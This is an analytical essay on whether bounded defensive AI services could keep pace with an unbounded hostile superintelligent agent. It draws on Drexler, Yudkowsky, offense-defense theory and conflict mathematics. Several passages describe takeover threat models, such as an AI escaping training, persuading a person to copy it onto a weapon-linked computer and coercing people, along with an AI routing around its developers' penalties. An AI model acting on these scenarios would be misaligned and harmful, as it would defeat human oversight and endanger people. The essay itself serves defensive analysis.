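# Can Bounded Defensive AI Services Keep Pace with an Unbounded Adversarial Agent?

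## What would it mean for bounded services to defend against an unbounded agent?

"AI services" is a picture of advanced artificial intelligence in which many separate systems each perform a defined task for someone, such as translating a text, designing an engine part or watching a network for intruders. Its fullest statement is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report K. Eric Drexler wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler contrasted it with an older picture, in which one superhumanly intelligent agent pursues its own goals across the whole world. Much of the argument over his proposal concerns which kind of system developers will build. If they build both, a different question is whether a world well supplied with services could defend itself against a hostile agent.

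Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2019), imagined that someone eventually builds a self-improving agent that works against human interests. The hope is that by then the world will already have superhuman anomaly detectors that might notice the problem, strategic planners that might work out how to get rid of the agent, and military research systems that might design the weapons needed. Critics answer that the agent doesn't have to beat any of these systems at its own job, since an attacker needs only a single weakness, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and many others put it. They argue that the agent can study the defenses, wait, and act where no service is monitoring.

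A bounded service is an AI system whose developers fix its task, resources and permitted effects in advance. These bounds do not limit its skill. Drexler's favorite example is translation, in which the system receives a text, translates it and is done. Knowing history, psychology and chemistry helps it translate better, and it could be superhuman in all of them without taking on any task beyond the next text. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) added that many services are agents in the ordinary sense. A self-driving car plans and acts, but it is still a service because it does something that somebody wants, in limited time and with limited resources.

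An unbounded agent is an AI system that pursues open-ended goals and chooses its own targets, methods and timing. Drexler assumes the agent is superintelligent, and he does not expect it to be especially hard to build. He writes that without controls, advanced AI technology will let people make systems that are "radically unsafe", and the services that build defenses could also help build the agent.

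### Supercapabilities and superpowers

Drexler is responding to a fear raised in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that could let an AI system shape the world's future: intelligence amplification, economic production, technology development, strategic planning, software hacking and social manipulation. Section 31 of Drexler's report depends on how Bostrom defines a superpower. An agent has one only if its abilities in that area substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilization, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler calls an ability that is merely enormous by present standards a "supercapability".

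An AI system that could find in an afternoon every flaw that a good security firm would find in a year would have a supercapability, regardless of what anyone else had. It would be a superpower only while nobody else had a comparable system. Once banks and power companies ran comparable systems on their own code, the first system would keep its capability but lose its superpower. Superintelligence brings supercapabilities, but superpowers also require an imbalance between systems, which may or may not arise.

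This shows that being far cleverer than any human doesn't by itself make an agent able to take over. It is a weaker reply to the critics, because Bostrom's bar is very high, and an agent could fall well short of outmatching all of civilization at hacking and still break into one particular weapons laboratory. Equal ability also gives defenders little assurance if attacking is much easier than defending. Drexler therefore needs a program as well as a definition, and he offers one in section 32.

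### The four steps

In section 32, Drexler makes the fairly narrow claim that a well-prepared world "need not be vulnerable" to later takeover by superintelligent agents, by which he means physical domination. He lists four things such a world would do.

Defense would begin with a design competition, before any threat exists. A red team has permission to imitate an adversary's attacks on an organization, and a blue team defends it. According to *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the red team's purpose is to improve the defense. Drexler would have superintelligent-level systems play both parts, with one side inventing attacks and the other inventing protective measures until the measures block the attacks with an ample margin.

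Drexler would let the simulations favor the attacker on questions of what is possible, for example by counting a doubtful weapon as a working one. On questions of quantity, they can favor the defender to any degree, because he expects a civilization that takes the problem seriously to mobilize enormous resources. He adds that a thorough competition would need a good approximation to what Bostrom calls technological completion, at least at the level of designs, which means knowing roughly what every important possible technology could do. If the red team fails to imagine an attack, the rest of the exercise will not account for it.

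The next step is to deploy in advance the security services that the competition favors, with more hardware and computing power than they need. Bostrom uses the term "differential technology development" for this kind of ordering, in which protective technology comes before dangerous technology.

After that, two activities go on indefinitely. Surveillance collects enough information about untrustworthy actors to set a reliable upper bound on what they could physically do. Like counting centrifuges, this doesn't require knowing what the agent wants. Physical security measures then keep enough capacity in reserve to prevent anything an actor within that bound could try. Drexler notes that crude measures might require harsh interventions or tight limits on the physical resources anyone may hold, while well-designed ones could be milder.

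This argument depends heavily on the word "physical". The surveillance Drexler describes would detect a factory or a stockpile much more readily than a forged instruction. He addresses hacking in a parenthesis, which points to operating systems with mathematically proven security guarantees, and he gives no separate step to social manipulation, which is also on Bostrom's list. If an agent persuades people to build things for it, the sensors will record the building but not the agent's role in it.

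### Who gets to prepare, and when

Drexler's argument, under the heading "Unopposed preparation enables strong defensive capabilities", depends on timing. He expects the automation of AI research to produce superintelligent-level services, including services for research and design, before anyone builds a superintelligent agent. People would then use those services to prepare defenses, unopposed by anything of comparable ability. When hostile agents do appear, they would face a world that already has capabilities comparable to theirs.

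The conclusion holds only if events happen in that order. If an agent is at large while the blue team is still drawing up designs, section 32 gives no reason to expect the defense to work. Drexler calls the analysis an abstract sketch, "not a map of a road", and says it raises more questions than it can explore.

Alexander gave two reasons to doubt that services would arrive before agents. One way to train a capable general reasoner is to let it teach itself in simulated worlds, which sounds a little like the evolutionary process that gave humans their drives. Agents might therefore be easier to produce than services and arrive earlier, perhaps without their designers recognizing them as agents. He also suspected that if a bounded planner is less effective than an agent, someone will feel pressure to build the agent. Drexler replies that an agent would add little value to a system that can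 develop any new service on request. This addresses what most customers would want, but it applies less to a developer who wants an advantage over everybody else.

Rival humans can also oppose the preparation. A government may regard somebody else's worldwide surveillance system as a threat, however impartial its makers say it is. Drexler acknowledges the problem, noting that today's defenses often rely on offensive weapons and that this feeds arms races, but he then sets aside questions of human perception and interest and describes the end state. In the 2018 talk, he said stability depended on taking "the right measures beforehand" and on many actors having aligned goals.

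Preparation can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for detecting software flaws may help malicious actors find and use them, and a competent red team's files would help them in the same way. Defenses also have to be implemented, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* observes that many organizations struggle with even basic security practices. Drexler's second step depends on a level of diligence that ordinary computer security has not reached.

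### What "fixed" can mean

A bounded service has a fixed task, but its defense does not have to be fixed. Consider a filter whose task is to inspect a company's email attachments and block malicious software (malware).

NIST's *vulnerability* entry defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit. An exploit is a working use of that weakness, and a patch is a change that removes it. Suppose the company's document reader has a vulnerability, and criminals have hidden an exploit for it in a fake invoice. Until the company installs a patch, it depends on the filter to stop the invoice. The filter relies partly on signatures, which are distinctive patterns taken from known attacks.

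If the filter is a frozen defense, it does not change after deployment. Drexler points out that each released version of an AI system can be a fixed, stable software object, which he considers an advantage because engineers can test exactly what they release. But criminals can also get a copy and test it, altering the invoice until it passes. That version will then keep passing at every company that uses the same filter. An excellent record against last year's malware is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter will work against attackers who can practice on a copy.

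An updated service keeps the same task, deciding whether a file is malicious, while its developers or an automated development system keep improving whatever performs it. Drexler prefers to gather data from many deployed copies, build a better version centrally, test it and send it out. The invoice that got through now works only for a limited time, because some hours or days after one company reports a break-in, every copy of the filter recognizes the trick. The outcome depends on how long the criminals need to find a new disguise, how long it goes unreported and how long the update takes. The developers could make the attacks unprofitable without producing a filter that catches every malicious file.

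Then the criminals stop using files. They telephone the payroll clerk, imitate the finance director's voice and ask for a transfer. Improving the filter doesn't help, because there is no file to inspect. The company needs a new service, perhaps one that confirms unusual payment requests through a separate channel. Drexler's model includes "the service of developing new services", and he argues that general intelligence amounts to an open-ended ability of that sort. The set of services can therefore grow while each one stays bounded.

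The objection that a fixed defense loses to an adaptive attacker is therefore strong against the frozen filter and partly holds against the updated filter. It needs further argument against a set of services that can add new services to itself. A critic would have to show that building a working new service after the first unexpected attack takes too long, or that the first such attack could be fatal.

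Drexler also has to explain how bounded services would respond quickly enough. He says that developing applications requires strong human guidance, which he regards as part of delivering what people want rather than as a source of delay. It may still slow the defense against an attacker that chooses when to strike. Services that detect threats, commission new services and deploy them without waiting for human approval would be fast, but they would look less and less bounded. If a committee has to approve each new service, the attacker has at least as long to act as the approval takes.

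### One balance per contest

How fast the defenders must be and how much they must spend depend on how hard it is to succeed at attack compared with defense, which scholars of war call the offense-defense balance. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account in a 1978 article on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe. For Jervis, offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and defense has the advantage when the reverse is true. He also asked whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces for attack.

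Jervis had armies and land in mind. Once people apply the idea to hacking or to biological weapons, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, suggest that it is sometimes more appropriate to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than of "the" balance, because each one is relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. It also changes with the level of spending. One of their measures, in slightly simplified notation, is

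R(D) = D / A_min(D)

where D is what the defender spends and A_min(D) is the least that an attacker can spend and still expect some chosen degree of success. If a company spends $10 million protecting a network and $1 million is just enough to expect a break-in, R is 10. A larger R means an easier attack.

R depends on D, but some earlier definitions treated it as constant. Under those definitions, if $3 million of offense is just enough to beat $1 million of defense, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall. An attacker can go around half a wall, so a complete wall is much more than twice as effective for roughly twice the money. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany took advantage of that in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done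 notably better in the same war if both sides had had twice the resources.

Even within computer security, the balance between offense and defense depends heavily on the target. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) examines Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges. By Slayton's estimate, it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. Intelligence was the great expense, because detailed knowledge of how engineers ran the centrifuges was generally not stored on computers. Breaking into an information system is far cheaper. Slayton concludes that the offense-defense balance is meaningful only for specific operations between specific adversaries.

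People have still tried to judge whether offense or defense has the advantage overall. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, found that scholars tend to think offense has the advantage in cyber conflict, though there is no consensus. For biosecurity, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage, and adds that AI may increase it.

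Drexler's program can work despite some unfavorable balances, but it needs the defenders' advantage in resources to exceed R in every domain where a loss would be intolerable. A hundredfold advantage should keep a hostile agent below the chosen degree of success where R is 10, but it is too small where R is 1,000. Giving the blue team an arbitrarily large advantage in a simulation shows how much would be enough, but somebody then has to supply it in every such domain, and an unbounded agent can attack in the one where R is highest.

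## Does an attacker really need only one gap?

The critics' central argument against Drexler is that an attacker can choose where to attack. People said the same of human attackers long before anyone said it of AI. The best-known wording comes from the Irish Republican Army (IRA). In October 1984 an IRA bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for her party's conference. It killed five people but left Thatcher unhurt. The IRA announced that it had been unlucky that day, but "we have only to be lucky once, you will have to be lucky always." Its bomber, Patrick Magee, had hidden the device behind a bath panel on the sixth floor more than three weeks earlier. Before Thatcher arrived, a police officer with a dog searched her suite and other rooms on the first floor, but nobody searched the other floors.

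Computer security specialists use the term "defender's dilemma" for the idea that an attacker needs only one gap, and it is also the title of a RAND Corporation report by Libicki, Ablon and Webb, *The Defender's Dilemma*. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Richard Bejtlich (2009) wrote that an intruder has to exploit only one machine in a company network, because in most places a foothold on one soon leads to the rest. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in the blog post *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*, gave two main reasons why attack is easier than defense on the internet: networked systems are very complex, and the attacker picks the time and method while the defender has to prepare for every kind of attack.

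### The security mindset

*The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) says that engineers think about how things can be made to work, while the security mindset means thinking about how they can be made to fail. Schneier's example is a children's ant farm that came with a card to fill in with an address, so that the company could mail the ants. His friend was surprised that ants came by mail, but Schneier was more interested in the fact that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. This difference in thinking explains why designers overlook gaps, but it doesn't show that there is always a gap to find.

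Eliezer Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) takes the idea further with the example of a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. That allows about 10^2400 inputs, and 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. Random inputs arriving at a billion per second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may find one. Years of trouble-free operation are therefore poor evidence of security, because attackers look for the inputs that never turn up by accident.

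Yudkowsky adds that if a system has no way of misbehaving, an attacker's superior intelligence is no use against it. So bounded services need not be as clever as the agent they face, but their designers can't rely on having imagined every attack. His example is password storage. A programmer with what he calls "ordinary paranoia" hides the password file in a protected part of the disk, then encrypts it, then hides the key. Someone with the full security mindset has the computer store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that it can compare with what a user types but cannot turn back into the password. Because the passwords themselves are not stored, an intruder can't get them even by reading the entire disk.

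Yudkowsky's other argument is about what happens after a defender blocks something. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI system that has the goal of making people happy and plans to give them heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for heroin, and it switches to cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it looks for a new one. They forbid it to drug anybody, and it plans to pay other people to do it. Each time, the best remaining plan is very similar to the one the programmers just ruled out. This pattern occurs only when the system searches for ways to reach a goal and has too many options for anyone to list. Tic-tac-toe has so few options that a programmer who forbids the center square can check every other square and confirm that none is a near-equivalent.

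The scenario concerns developers correcting their own AI. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied on the Arbital page that reasonable people are unlikely to build a system that way, since maximizing a goal minus a list of penalties looks bound to fail. That may be a good answer for developers, but defenders can't redesign a hostile agent. The criminals who gave up on infected invoices and telephoned the payroll clerk followed the same pattern.

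Still, an attacker whose best strategy is blocked has to use its next best one. If it has to bribe an employee instead of emailing a file, the defender has gained something, even though a way in remains. Once the defender has blocked enough strategies, the best one left could be slow, expensive or easy to notice. Yudkowsky recommends whitelisting, which means permitting only approved actions instead of forbidding known bad ones. A bank can whitelist actions in its payment system, but not what strangers say to its staff.

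### Two calculations

Suppose an attacker has n independent targets and breaches each with probability p. The chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 1,000 targets and p = 0.001 for each, the attacker has about a 63% chance of breaching at least one. To reduce that chance to 1%, the defender would have to make p about a hundred times smaller for every target. If the attacker gets ten independent rounds of attempts, the 63% chance rises to 99.995%.

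Bejtlich answered with what he called the "intruder's dilemma": the defender has to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to start responding. Even one compromised machine offers many kinds of signs, and an intruder who spreads to others leaves more. If an attack takes k steps and the defenders independently detect each with probability d, the whole attack stays hidden with probability

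(1 − d)^k

If an attack takes ten steps and defenders have a 20% chance of detecting each one, the whole attack has about an 11% chance of going undetected, so defenders would still notice roughly nine attacks in ten. Bejtlich's condition is that defenders need enough visibility into their systems, and security teams often lack it because other departments own the computers.

The Brighton case fits this pattern too. Investigators matched a partial palm print on a hotel registration card to Magee. In June 1985, police following another IRA member saw the two men meet and arrested Magee and four others. A list they found on one of the group led them to a bomb in a London hotel, set to explode the following month. Detection prevented a second attack, though it came too late for the people who died in Brighton.

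Both formulas are right, and they can be combined. Suppose the attacker tries one target after another, and each failed attempt carries a probability c of getting the attacker caught and stopped for good. If there are plenty of targets, the chance of eventually breaching one is about

p / (p + c)

With p = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the attacker's chance of success is 9% instead of 63%. A 1% risk of capture after each failure protects the defender about as well as making every target ten times as secure.

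But if the attacker loses nothing by failing, c is zero and the attacker eventually gets in. In *The Problem with Automated Defenses*, Bejtlich called automated defenses the easiest to penetrate because an intruder can keep trying. Criminals who test a fake invoice on their own copy of a filter lose nothing when the filter catches it, and they can test attacks the same way on any defensive AI service that anyone can buy. The intruder's dilemma also weakens if the intruder can start over. An attacker who completes a ten-step attack unnoticed only 11% of the time, but can try 20 times without penalty, has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

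Time matters as much as retries. If the defenders' response takes as long as three of the ten steps, an alarm during the last three comes too late to stop the attack, and the attacker's chance of success rises from 11% to 21%. Alarms can't stop an agent that completes all ten steps before anyone can respond. Securosis' *Making Bets* quotes Bejtlich's test of a security operation: "How fast can you detect and correct failures?" In the models in *The Polarity Problem*, a paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, even an excellent defense arrives too late if the defender's lag plus the time it needs to develop the defense exceeds the time an AI attacker needs to develop its attack.

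Yudkowsky would avoid the race where possible. He advises making an AI system wait for a human "yes" before it uses any new capability, rather than relying on a human operator to watch it and press a stop button. Defenders can build that rule into machines they control, but not into a hostile agent's own machines.

### Layers that fail together

Most security plans use defense in depth, several protective layers that an attacker must get through in turn. If each of three layers lets through one attack in ten, and the layers fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through all three.

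The weak point in the case for layered defenses is the assumption that the layers fail independently. In the MIRI dialogue, a programmer who hides one encryption key is tempted to hide seven. But an intruder who has found two of them has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and will get the other five the same way. The extra code for hiding the keys may contain the flaw that makes this possible. The dialogue also imagines an amateur who applies twenty homemade codes in sequence, confident that they can't all be breakable, but an intern at the US National Security Agency cracks the result in an afternoon.

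Suppose there is a 5% chance that the attacker finds a way around all three layers at once. The attacker's overall chance of getting through is then about 5.1%, about 50 times the figure for independent layers. Adding a fourth layer that the same method also gets around lowers the chance only to about 5.0%.

Dependence also changes the other calculations, sometimes in the defender's favor. If all 1,000 targets run the same software and share a single flaw, the chance of at least one breach falls from 63% to 0.1%, but an attacker who finds the flaw can breach all 1,000. Dependence also makes detection harder. An intruder with a stolen administrator password may make every step look like routine maintenance, so ten steps give the defenders little more than one real chance to notice, and the attack stays hidden about 80% of the time instead of 11%. As with shared software, a society that built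 most of its defensive services on one underlying AI model would have fewer separate weaknesses but much larger losses when someone found one.

Yudkowsky accepts layered defenses, but he wants one main defense that is supposed to hold by itself, with fallbacks behind it as long as they don't add complexity that creates new openings. An email filter and a rule that someone must confirm large payments in person are useful together because the same trick is unlikely to defeat both.

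### Does the agent mind getting caught?

Detection lets defenders stop an attack, and it may also discourage attackers from trying. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) studies this deterrent effect among parties who want to compute something together without revealing their private data, such as two hospitals counting the patients they share. Earlier work had mostly assumed either that participants follow the rules while trying to learn what they can, or that they may do anything. Protocols built on the first assumption give weak protection, and those built on the second were too inefficient for most practical uses.

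Aumann and Lindell proposed an adversary in between, a "covert" one who will cheat but doesn't want to be caught. Their protocols guarantee that the honest parties catch any cheating with at least some chosen probability ε, the deterrence factor. In the basic version, one party prepares two encrypted copies of the computation, and the other picks one at random to open and inspect. If one copy is incorrectly built, the inspector finds it half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε is 9/10. In the most efficient variant, using two copies takes only twice the work of a protocol that assumes everyone follows the rules.

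Whether this deters anybody depends on the stakes. If a cheat gains G when undetected and loses L when caught, cheating pays only if

(1 − ε) × G > ε × L

At ε = 1/2 the loss has to match the gain, while at ε = 9/10 a loss one-ninth as large is enough. Raising L also helps. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the method by giving the honest party a certificate of the cheating to show a judge, on the theory that fear of public humiliation or legal trouble makes even a small ε sufficient.

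Aumann and Lindell had in mind companies, politicians and diplomats who would be badly hurt by the embarrassment. An AI agent may not care about embarrassment, but the inequality requires only that capture would set back the agent's own goals. Shutting an agent down stops it from pursuing those goals, so L is not automatically zero. L could be small, though, if the agent has copies running elsewhere or expects its developers to replace it soon anyway.

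The gain may also be enormous. If G is a thousand times L, the defenders need to catch more than 99.9% of attempts before attacking stops being worthwhile. A successful takeover would also leave nobody able to punish the winner. Deterrence works much better on people who expect to deal with each other again, but *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post about a world with many AI systems that follow human orders, describes the rivalry between them as a game played only once, in which whoever attacks first probably wins.

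The strongest version of Aumann and Lindell's definition avoids this difficulty because detection cancels the computation, so a cheat who gets caught learns nothing. When ε reaches 1, this version is equivalent to full security against an adversary who will do anything. Defenders facing an agent that can't be deterred need detection like this, which stops the attack in progress. Drexler's plan to limit what untrusted actors can physically do, and to keep enough capacity in reserve to stop them, doesn't depend on deterring the agent either. Deterrence may be more useful against the agent's human helpers, because they can go to prison and any of them might talk.

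### What counts as "sufficient"

A forum post on takeover-level AI states the critics' argument in its most general form, as the "single domain theorem": if the attacker can beat the defense in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover, the whole defense fails. This is true by definition, since "sufficient for takeover" means that winning there is enough. The theorem does not establish how many such domains exist, or whether any do, and the post acknowledges that it is unclear how strong an attacker would need to be in a single domain.

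The defenders' odds depend heavily on how many targets would give the attacker a takeover. Suppose again that there are 1,000 targets, each with a 0.1% chance of a breach. If breaching any one of them is enough for takeover, the defenders lose 63% of the time. If only three of them would each be enough, the defenders lose 0.3% of the time. They will probably still suffer a breach somewhere else, but they can clean up afterward.

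The attack in the post's own illustration depends on more than one domain. An AI system escapes from its training environment, persuades a person to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again unless people obey. Computer security, staff vetting, weapons controls and governments that refuse to give in could each interrupt the attack, so the agent has to succeed at every stage, as in Bejtlich's dilemma.

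Some evidence suggests that most breaches are survivable. In a 2009 post on the TaoSecurity blog, Bejtlich said he had asked readers for cases in which an intrusion destroyed the victim organization, and that such cases were hard to find. He explained that a spy working for a competitor has little reason to destroy the company he is stealing from. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that wants to destroy its victims, so the record of human espionage offers only limited reassurance.

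Breaches that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. The MIRI dialogue quotes a security blog's warning that clever attackers manage to combine them this way surprisingly often. The blog's example is companies that sent email with a made-up return address at donotreply.com, assuming replies would go nowhere. Someone registered the domain and began receiving the replies, which included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Similarly, robbing a bank is not a takeover, but the money could pay people to build something more dangerous. Defenders therefore have to consider which combinations of losses would be enough for a takeover, and there may be many more combinations than single domains. But every additional theft or recruit is another step that somebody might notice.

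Imagining the worst thing that could happen in a domain makes it easy to declare that domain sufficient. Schneier, though he insists on thinking like an attacker, warned in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010) that this habit produces "a certain blindness." A critic who says that winning at hacking is enough should be able to describe the steps from there to physical control and explain why nobody interrupts them. For most stolen passwords and crashed servers, there are many such steps. The forum post suggests that an extremely deadly biological weapon might be enough by itself, and in that case there could be very few, because an attacker who has released a pathogen that spreads without further help has no more steps to hide.

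## How far can greater resources make up for the defender's burden?

Defenders who have to cover many weak points can still win if they have enough resources, and Drexler expects that they will. How much those resources protect them depends on the kind of attack, and in some contests the attacker gains at first as both sides invest more.

### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe built simple models of two conflicts, a ground invasion and a search for software flaws, and asked what happens as attacker and defender increase their investments together. In both models, increasing investment favors the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They call this pattern OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive".

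In the invasion model, the defender holds a border with, say, ten points where the attacker might strike, and spreads troops evenly because it doesn't know which one the attacker will choose. To break through, the attacker needs more than twice the force stationed at that point. Crowding limits the useful force at any one point to one unit. If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker sends everything to one point, loses 0.2 units overcoming the garrison and gets 0.8 through. If each side has five units, every garrison is half a unit strong, so the one unit the attacker can usefully send is not enough to break through.

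The software model concerns zero days, which are flaws known to the attacker but not the defender. Suppose a system has ten flaws and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so most of the attacker's discoveries stay useful. A defender who searches hard enough finds nearly all the flaws first.

| Investment by each side | Force that breaks through | Zero days the attacker can expect |
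| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio R, the defender's spending divided by the least an attacker needs to spend, rises and falls in the same way. If the defender puts five units into finding flaws, an attacker needs only two to expect to find one zero-day, so R is 2.5. If the defender puts in nine, the attacker needs ten, and R is 0.9.

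This pattern arises whenever four conditions hold. First, full coverage of a point stops attacks there. Second, at some level of spending the defender can cover every point fully, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call saturation. Third, below that level, at least one point is covered thinly enough to exploit. Fourth, the attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and fails otherwise.

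Their historical example is the Allied landing in Normandy in 1944. A long deception campaign made the German army spread its troops over many plausible landing sites, and the Allies then arrived in superior numbers on five beaches. Germany could have defended all the plausible sites more comfortably if both sides had had much larger armies, while the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything if both armies had been much smaller.

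Missile attacks on a warship probably don't meet the saturation condition, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before they formed a wall around the ship. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of a hit and the ship fires two at every incoming missile. Then 4% of the missiles get past, which is an average of 0.4 out of ten but four out of a hundred, so growth on both sides makes the ship's position worse. Defensive drones might do better, since they could hover and engage several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain that they would.

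Saturation also requires a finite list of points. An unbounded agent can look for unlisted points, and programmers add flaws as they write new software, so whether the flaws in real systems ever run out is an empirical question. Still, the models lend some support to Drexler's plan for unopposed preparation. The middle of the table is dangerous because both sides reach it at the same time. If the defenders have already put in nine units when the attacker puts in its first, the attacker can expect only a tenth of a zero day.

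### Twenty fronts and a hundredfold advantage

Garfinkel and Dafoe's models have a single round, and in them the defender can eventually cover everything. A formula from the economics of conflict is useful for defenders who never get that far. Let A be the attacker's spending, D the defender's, and n the number of fronts that the defender has to cover equally. The attacker puts everything into one front and succeeds with probability

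p = A^m / (A^m + (D/n)^m)

The exponent m measures how strongly spending affects the result. If m is zero, spending makes no difference and the attacker wins half the time. If m is large, whoever spends more on that front almost always wins.

With D = 100A and n = 20, the defender's hundredfold advantage shrinks to fivefold on each front. The attacker's chance is 1/6 if m = 1 and 1/26 if m = 2. To reduce that chance to 1%, the defender has to outspend the attacker nearly 2,000 to 1 if m = 1, but only about 200 to 1 if m = 2. With 200 fronts, the attacker outspends the defender two to one wherever it strikes. A higher m then helps the attacker, whose chance is 67% at m = 1 and 80% at m = 2.

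In some domains, m may be close to zero. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives an example in which even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find cures for toxic agents developed by a somewhat weaker model. More money for cures would then achieve little, and defenders would do better to spend it on keeping the adversarial AI away from laboratories.

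Retries help the attacker a great deal if its investment survives failure. Ten independent attempts at full strength raise its chance of success to 84% at m = 1 and 32% at m = 2. But if it has to divide one budget among ten attempts, its chance is 18% at m = 1, hardly better than with a single attempt, and at m = 2 it drops from 4% to 0.4%. A hacking tool, unlike a missile, can be used again after a failed attempt, unless the defenders capture it and patch the flaw it uses.

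The defender can gain in a similar way by moving resources after detecting an attack. Suppose it spreads half its budget over the twenty fronts and keeps the other half in reserve. If the reserve arrives in time, the defender has more than fifty times the attacker's spending at the point of attack, and at m = 1 the attacker's chance of success falls from 17% to about 2%. If the reserve arrives late, the front has only half the spending it would have had without a reserve, and the attacker's chance rises to 29%. The reserve is worth having if it arrives in time for more than about 45% of attacks. At m = 2 it has to arrive in time for more than 72%, because underfunding a front does more harm when spending matters more.

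The number of fronts is usually much smaller than the number of machines. A patch takes about as much work to write for ten computers as for ten million, so everyone who runs the same software can share one defense. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains why this sharing is incomplete. Large technology firms will pay for frontier defenses, and some of the benefit reaches their customers, but many customers run enough homegrown software to need their own investments in defense. A regional water company in that position is a separate front with far less than an equal share of society's defensive budget, so an attacker can choose to target it.

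### The price of an interception

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender pays to cancel one unit of attack, divided by what that unit costs the attacker. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the total cost of the forces on each side. In an arms race, the cost of the next unit matters more. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, made this a test for American missile defense in a 1985 speech. The defense had to be able to survive an attack and be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defense had to be cheaper than adding enough missiles to overcome it. Otherwise the Soviet Union could respond to every improvement by building more missiles.

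Drone warfare is a familiar example of the defender's burden. Public estimates put Russia's Shahed-type attack drones at roughly $20,000 to $50,000 each, while the newest Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million. If a drone costs $35,000 and one missile destroys it, the defender spends about 114 times as much as the attacker, so even a defender with a hundred times the attacker's money would run out first. It would probably run out of missiles even sooner, because Lockheed Martin delivered about 600 of them in 2025, while Russia has launched several thousand drones in a single month.

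Ukrainian companies now make interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each. At $3,000 each, and with two needed for every kill, the ratio falls to 0.17, not counting radars and crews. That easily passes Nitze's test, at least against slow drones. But the interceptors can't stop ballistic missiles, so Ukraine still needs Patriots, and Russia can shift its spending toward weapons that are expensive to intercept.

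A $4 million missile that saves a $200 million power station can be worth firing even if the attacker's weapon cost far less. A rich defender can also sustain a ratio of defensive to offensive costs well above 1, as long as its advantage in wealth is larger than that ratio. In computer security, the ratio is hard to establish. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that defensive spending outpaces offensive spending and that some people take this as a sign that attack is easier, but estimates of the costs vary widely. Defenders might also spend more simply because they have more to protect.

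Cheap weapons have a further advantage, which is that many of them can fight at once. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester described it during the First World War. Suppose X and Y are the numbers on each side, each fighter can aim at any enemy, and x and y are the rates at which one fighter on each side destroys opponents. Then

dX/dt = −yY and dY/dt = −xX

and it follows that xX² − yY² stays constant through the battle. A side's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. If 1,000 fighters meet 500 of equal quality, the larger side wins with about 866 left. To hold their own, the 500 would each have to be four times as effective.

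Under the square law, dividing a force also weakens it. If the 1,000 split into two groups of 500 and the enemy can fight the groups one after the other, a single force of about 707 is an even match for them. If they split into twenty groups of 50, a force of about 224 is enough.

This law stops applying when fighters can't concentrate their fire. If soldiers shoot blindly into an area, or fight one-on-one in a narrow pass, doubling their numbers only doubles their strength. Hacking fits Lanchester's assumptions even less. A million copies of an exploit do no better than one against a patched server, and blocking one copy doesn't weaken the others. Greater numbers help a hacker by letting it try more targets in less time.

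### Spare copies

Redundancy, or keeping more copies than one needs, can make an attack more expensive. Suppose a hospital can work as long as one copy of its patient records survives, and destroying each copy costs an attacker $1 million. With three copies on three differently built systems, the attack costs $3 million. But if all three systems run the same software, one exploit may destroy every copy for little more than $1 million.

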